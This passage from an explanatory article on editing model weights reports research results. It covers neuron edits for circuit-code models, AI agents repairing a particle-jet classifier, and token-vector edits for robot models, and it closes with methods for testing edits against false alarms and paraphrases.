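| RTLLM (circuit code) | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| CVDP (circuit code) | 9.0% | 17.3% |
| ChipBench (circuit code) | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 67.7% | 77.5% |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 84.8% | 91.5% |

Python scores rose even though no Python task contributed to the edits. The VerilogEval result is partly optimistic because the first evaluation on this test revealed the reset problem, which the next round of edits targeted. On a separate pool of 10,824 practice tasks, the last two rounds added 1.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 on VerilogEval.

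The first of four rounds gave the largest gain, raising VerilogEval accuracy by 12.8 points, mainly by keeping the model from reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The neuron that does this is active everywhere, unlike a selective detector, and lowers the score of the word "Wait" by 6, which reduces the word's odds about 400-fold. Like Syed's edit, it works as a bias, here against a single word.

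The neurons with specific triggers also reduced the mistakes they targeted. For example, one that acts after the word "output" in a list of a circuit's connections cut duplicate declarations from 27 to 3. But some mistakes had no suitable trigger. Timing errors in circuits with several states do not begin at one recognisable token, so Farazi and colleagues could not correct them this way.

They also derived a formula for how much an edit can improve accuracy:

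gain = P(the answer changes) × (share of changed answers fixed − share broken).

If an edit changes 10% of answers, fixing 30% of those and breaking 10% of them, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. An edit for a rare mistake therefore cannot raise overall accuracy much, however well it works. An edit can also change behaviour without improving results. In a larger model, adding two neurons raised the number of first answers that tested the code from 181 to 198 out of 200, but the model solved seven tasks it had previously failed and failed seven it had previously solved.

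### Results for a particle-physics model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, tested edits on a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. At a chosen setting, the model accepted 80% of the jets from W bosons. Adding a single photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum, which should make almost no difference, reduced this to 54%. Acceptance fell because very weak neutral particles happened to appear in only one of two similar training datasets, so the model treated them as a sign of which dataset a jet came from.

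The researchers asked agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to repair the weights. The agents could query an evaluation tool 50 times but could not use gradients. In most runs, they used a few MLP neurons in an early block to detect weak neutral particles, then made the rest of the network ignore those particles. The problem suits threshold detectors unusually well because the particles to detect are those below a certain energy.

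The table compares the median of three runs with two other methods. "Reaction left" is the share of the original reaction to weak particles that remains. The third column compares the model's response to real physical changes with the original response, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | Reaction left | Response to real changes | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |
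| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing SAE directions | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |

All three methods restored the share of accepted W jets to 78 or 79%, and none noticeably changed accuracy on normal jets. The SAE edit changed the fewest parameters but made the model less sensitive to real differences between jets, a side effect that does not show up in the accuracy figure.

The agents' results varied between runs with identical instructions. One run changed 142 parameters and another more than 10,000, and the remaining error differed by up to a factor of three. In a medium-sized version of the model, two of the three runs fixed the classification but left the problem in a part of the model that generates jets.

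Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also checked whether any neurons in the original model could serve as detectors. With thresholds high enough to avoid all false alarms on normal particles, the best single neuron they tested fired on 62% of weak particles, while the units of three SAEs fired on 73%, 82% and 89%. An editor who relied on existing neurons would have missed more weak particles, although the agents' added detectors show that a repair does not need an SAE.

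### Results for robot models

The clearest success with a robot model came from editing token vectors rather than MLP neurons. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, studied a model that could turn on a simulated stove when told to in familiar words, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, moved the vectors for 65 tokens closer to those of familiar words such as "stove".

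On 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen, success rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit fixed 48 failures and caused four new ones. No outcome changed for the 430 instructions without any of the edited tokens, because the model uses a token's vector only when the token is present. But this kind of edit applies wherever the token appears, whatever the word means there.

Astra also built a detector for another robot model, FastWAM. Adding irrelevant technical labels to the instructions reduced this model's success from 70.0% to 48.6%. The detector computed

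GELU(32(d·x − 1)) ÷ 32,

where d is a direction that separates instructions with labels from those without. Multiplying by 32 inside the function and dividing by 32 outside makes GELU almost as sharp as ReLU. Its most negative output shrinks from about −0.17 to −0.005. Further edits used the detector's output to reduce the model's attention to the labels.

With labels, success on new tasks rose from 334 to 359 out of 700. But the edit failed a check on reworded instructions that Astra had held out, so Astra decided to withdraw it. In a later test of 60 attempts on reworded instructions without labels, three successes became failures and no failure became a success. This also suggests that the edit does not help with reworded instructions, although the sample was small. Three further sessions started from Astra's notes, but none produced an edit with a significant gain.

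The problem may come partly from how Astra chose d. It averaged over all the tokens in each instruction and made d perpendicular to the averages for normal and reworded instructions. But the detector acts on individual tokens, so a reworded instruction can average zero along d and still contain a token above the threshold of 1.

### How to test an edit

A detector needs testing on new examples of its trigger, because a direction can separate the examples used to choose it but fail on others. Farazi and colleagues kept a trigger only if its detector also separated new examples, and they counted how often the detector fired on several hundred thousand ordinary tokens. A large sample of ordinary tokens is essential because even rare false alarms can affect many answers. A detector that wrongly fires on one token in 10,000 will raise at least one false alarm in about 10% of 1,000-token answers.

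Paraphrases test whether the detector responds to a meaning or to particular words. The FastWAM detector improved average success and would have passed a test using only labelled instructions, so the paraphrase check was decisive. The test also needs enough paraphrases. In a first sample of 200 reworded instructions, one of Astra's token edits fixed three failures and caused none, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). On all 765, the same edit fixed 18 failures and caused five (p = 0.01).

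Both of these comparisons ran the original and edited models on the same tasks and counted only the outcomes that changed. This is more sensitive than comparing two success rates and reveals edits that break as many tasks as they fix. A control edit of the same size is also useful. When Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 token vectors by equal distances in random directions, success fell slightly, to 85.2%, so the direction of the changes mattered.

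Tests on unrelated tasks should cover the different ways people use the model. Multiple-choice questions may not reveal changes in how it writes or searches for information. The jet model needed separate tests for classification, generation and sensitivity to real physical changes, because an edit could pass one and fail another.

Developers also need to repeat all of these tests after each new edit, because edits can interact. If ten detectors each fire wrongly on one token in 10,000, and never on the same token, about 63% of 1,000-token answers contain a false alarm. Earlier edits also change the vectors that later detectors receive, so a threshold that worked before may no longer work.

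Syed's experiments show that combining edits can help or hurt, depending on their strength. Astra had separately reduced the same small model's looping by changing the write vectors of 64 neurons in each of two layers, reversing the part of these vectors along one direction and multiplying it by five. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit gave an accuracy of 52.1% and Syed's largest edit 45.6%. Applying both at full strength gave 49.7%, worse than Astra's edit alone, because the model stopped reasoning too early. With Syed's edit at half strength, the combination reached 62.2%.
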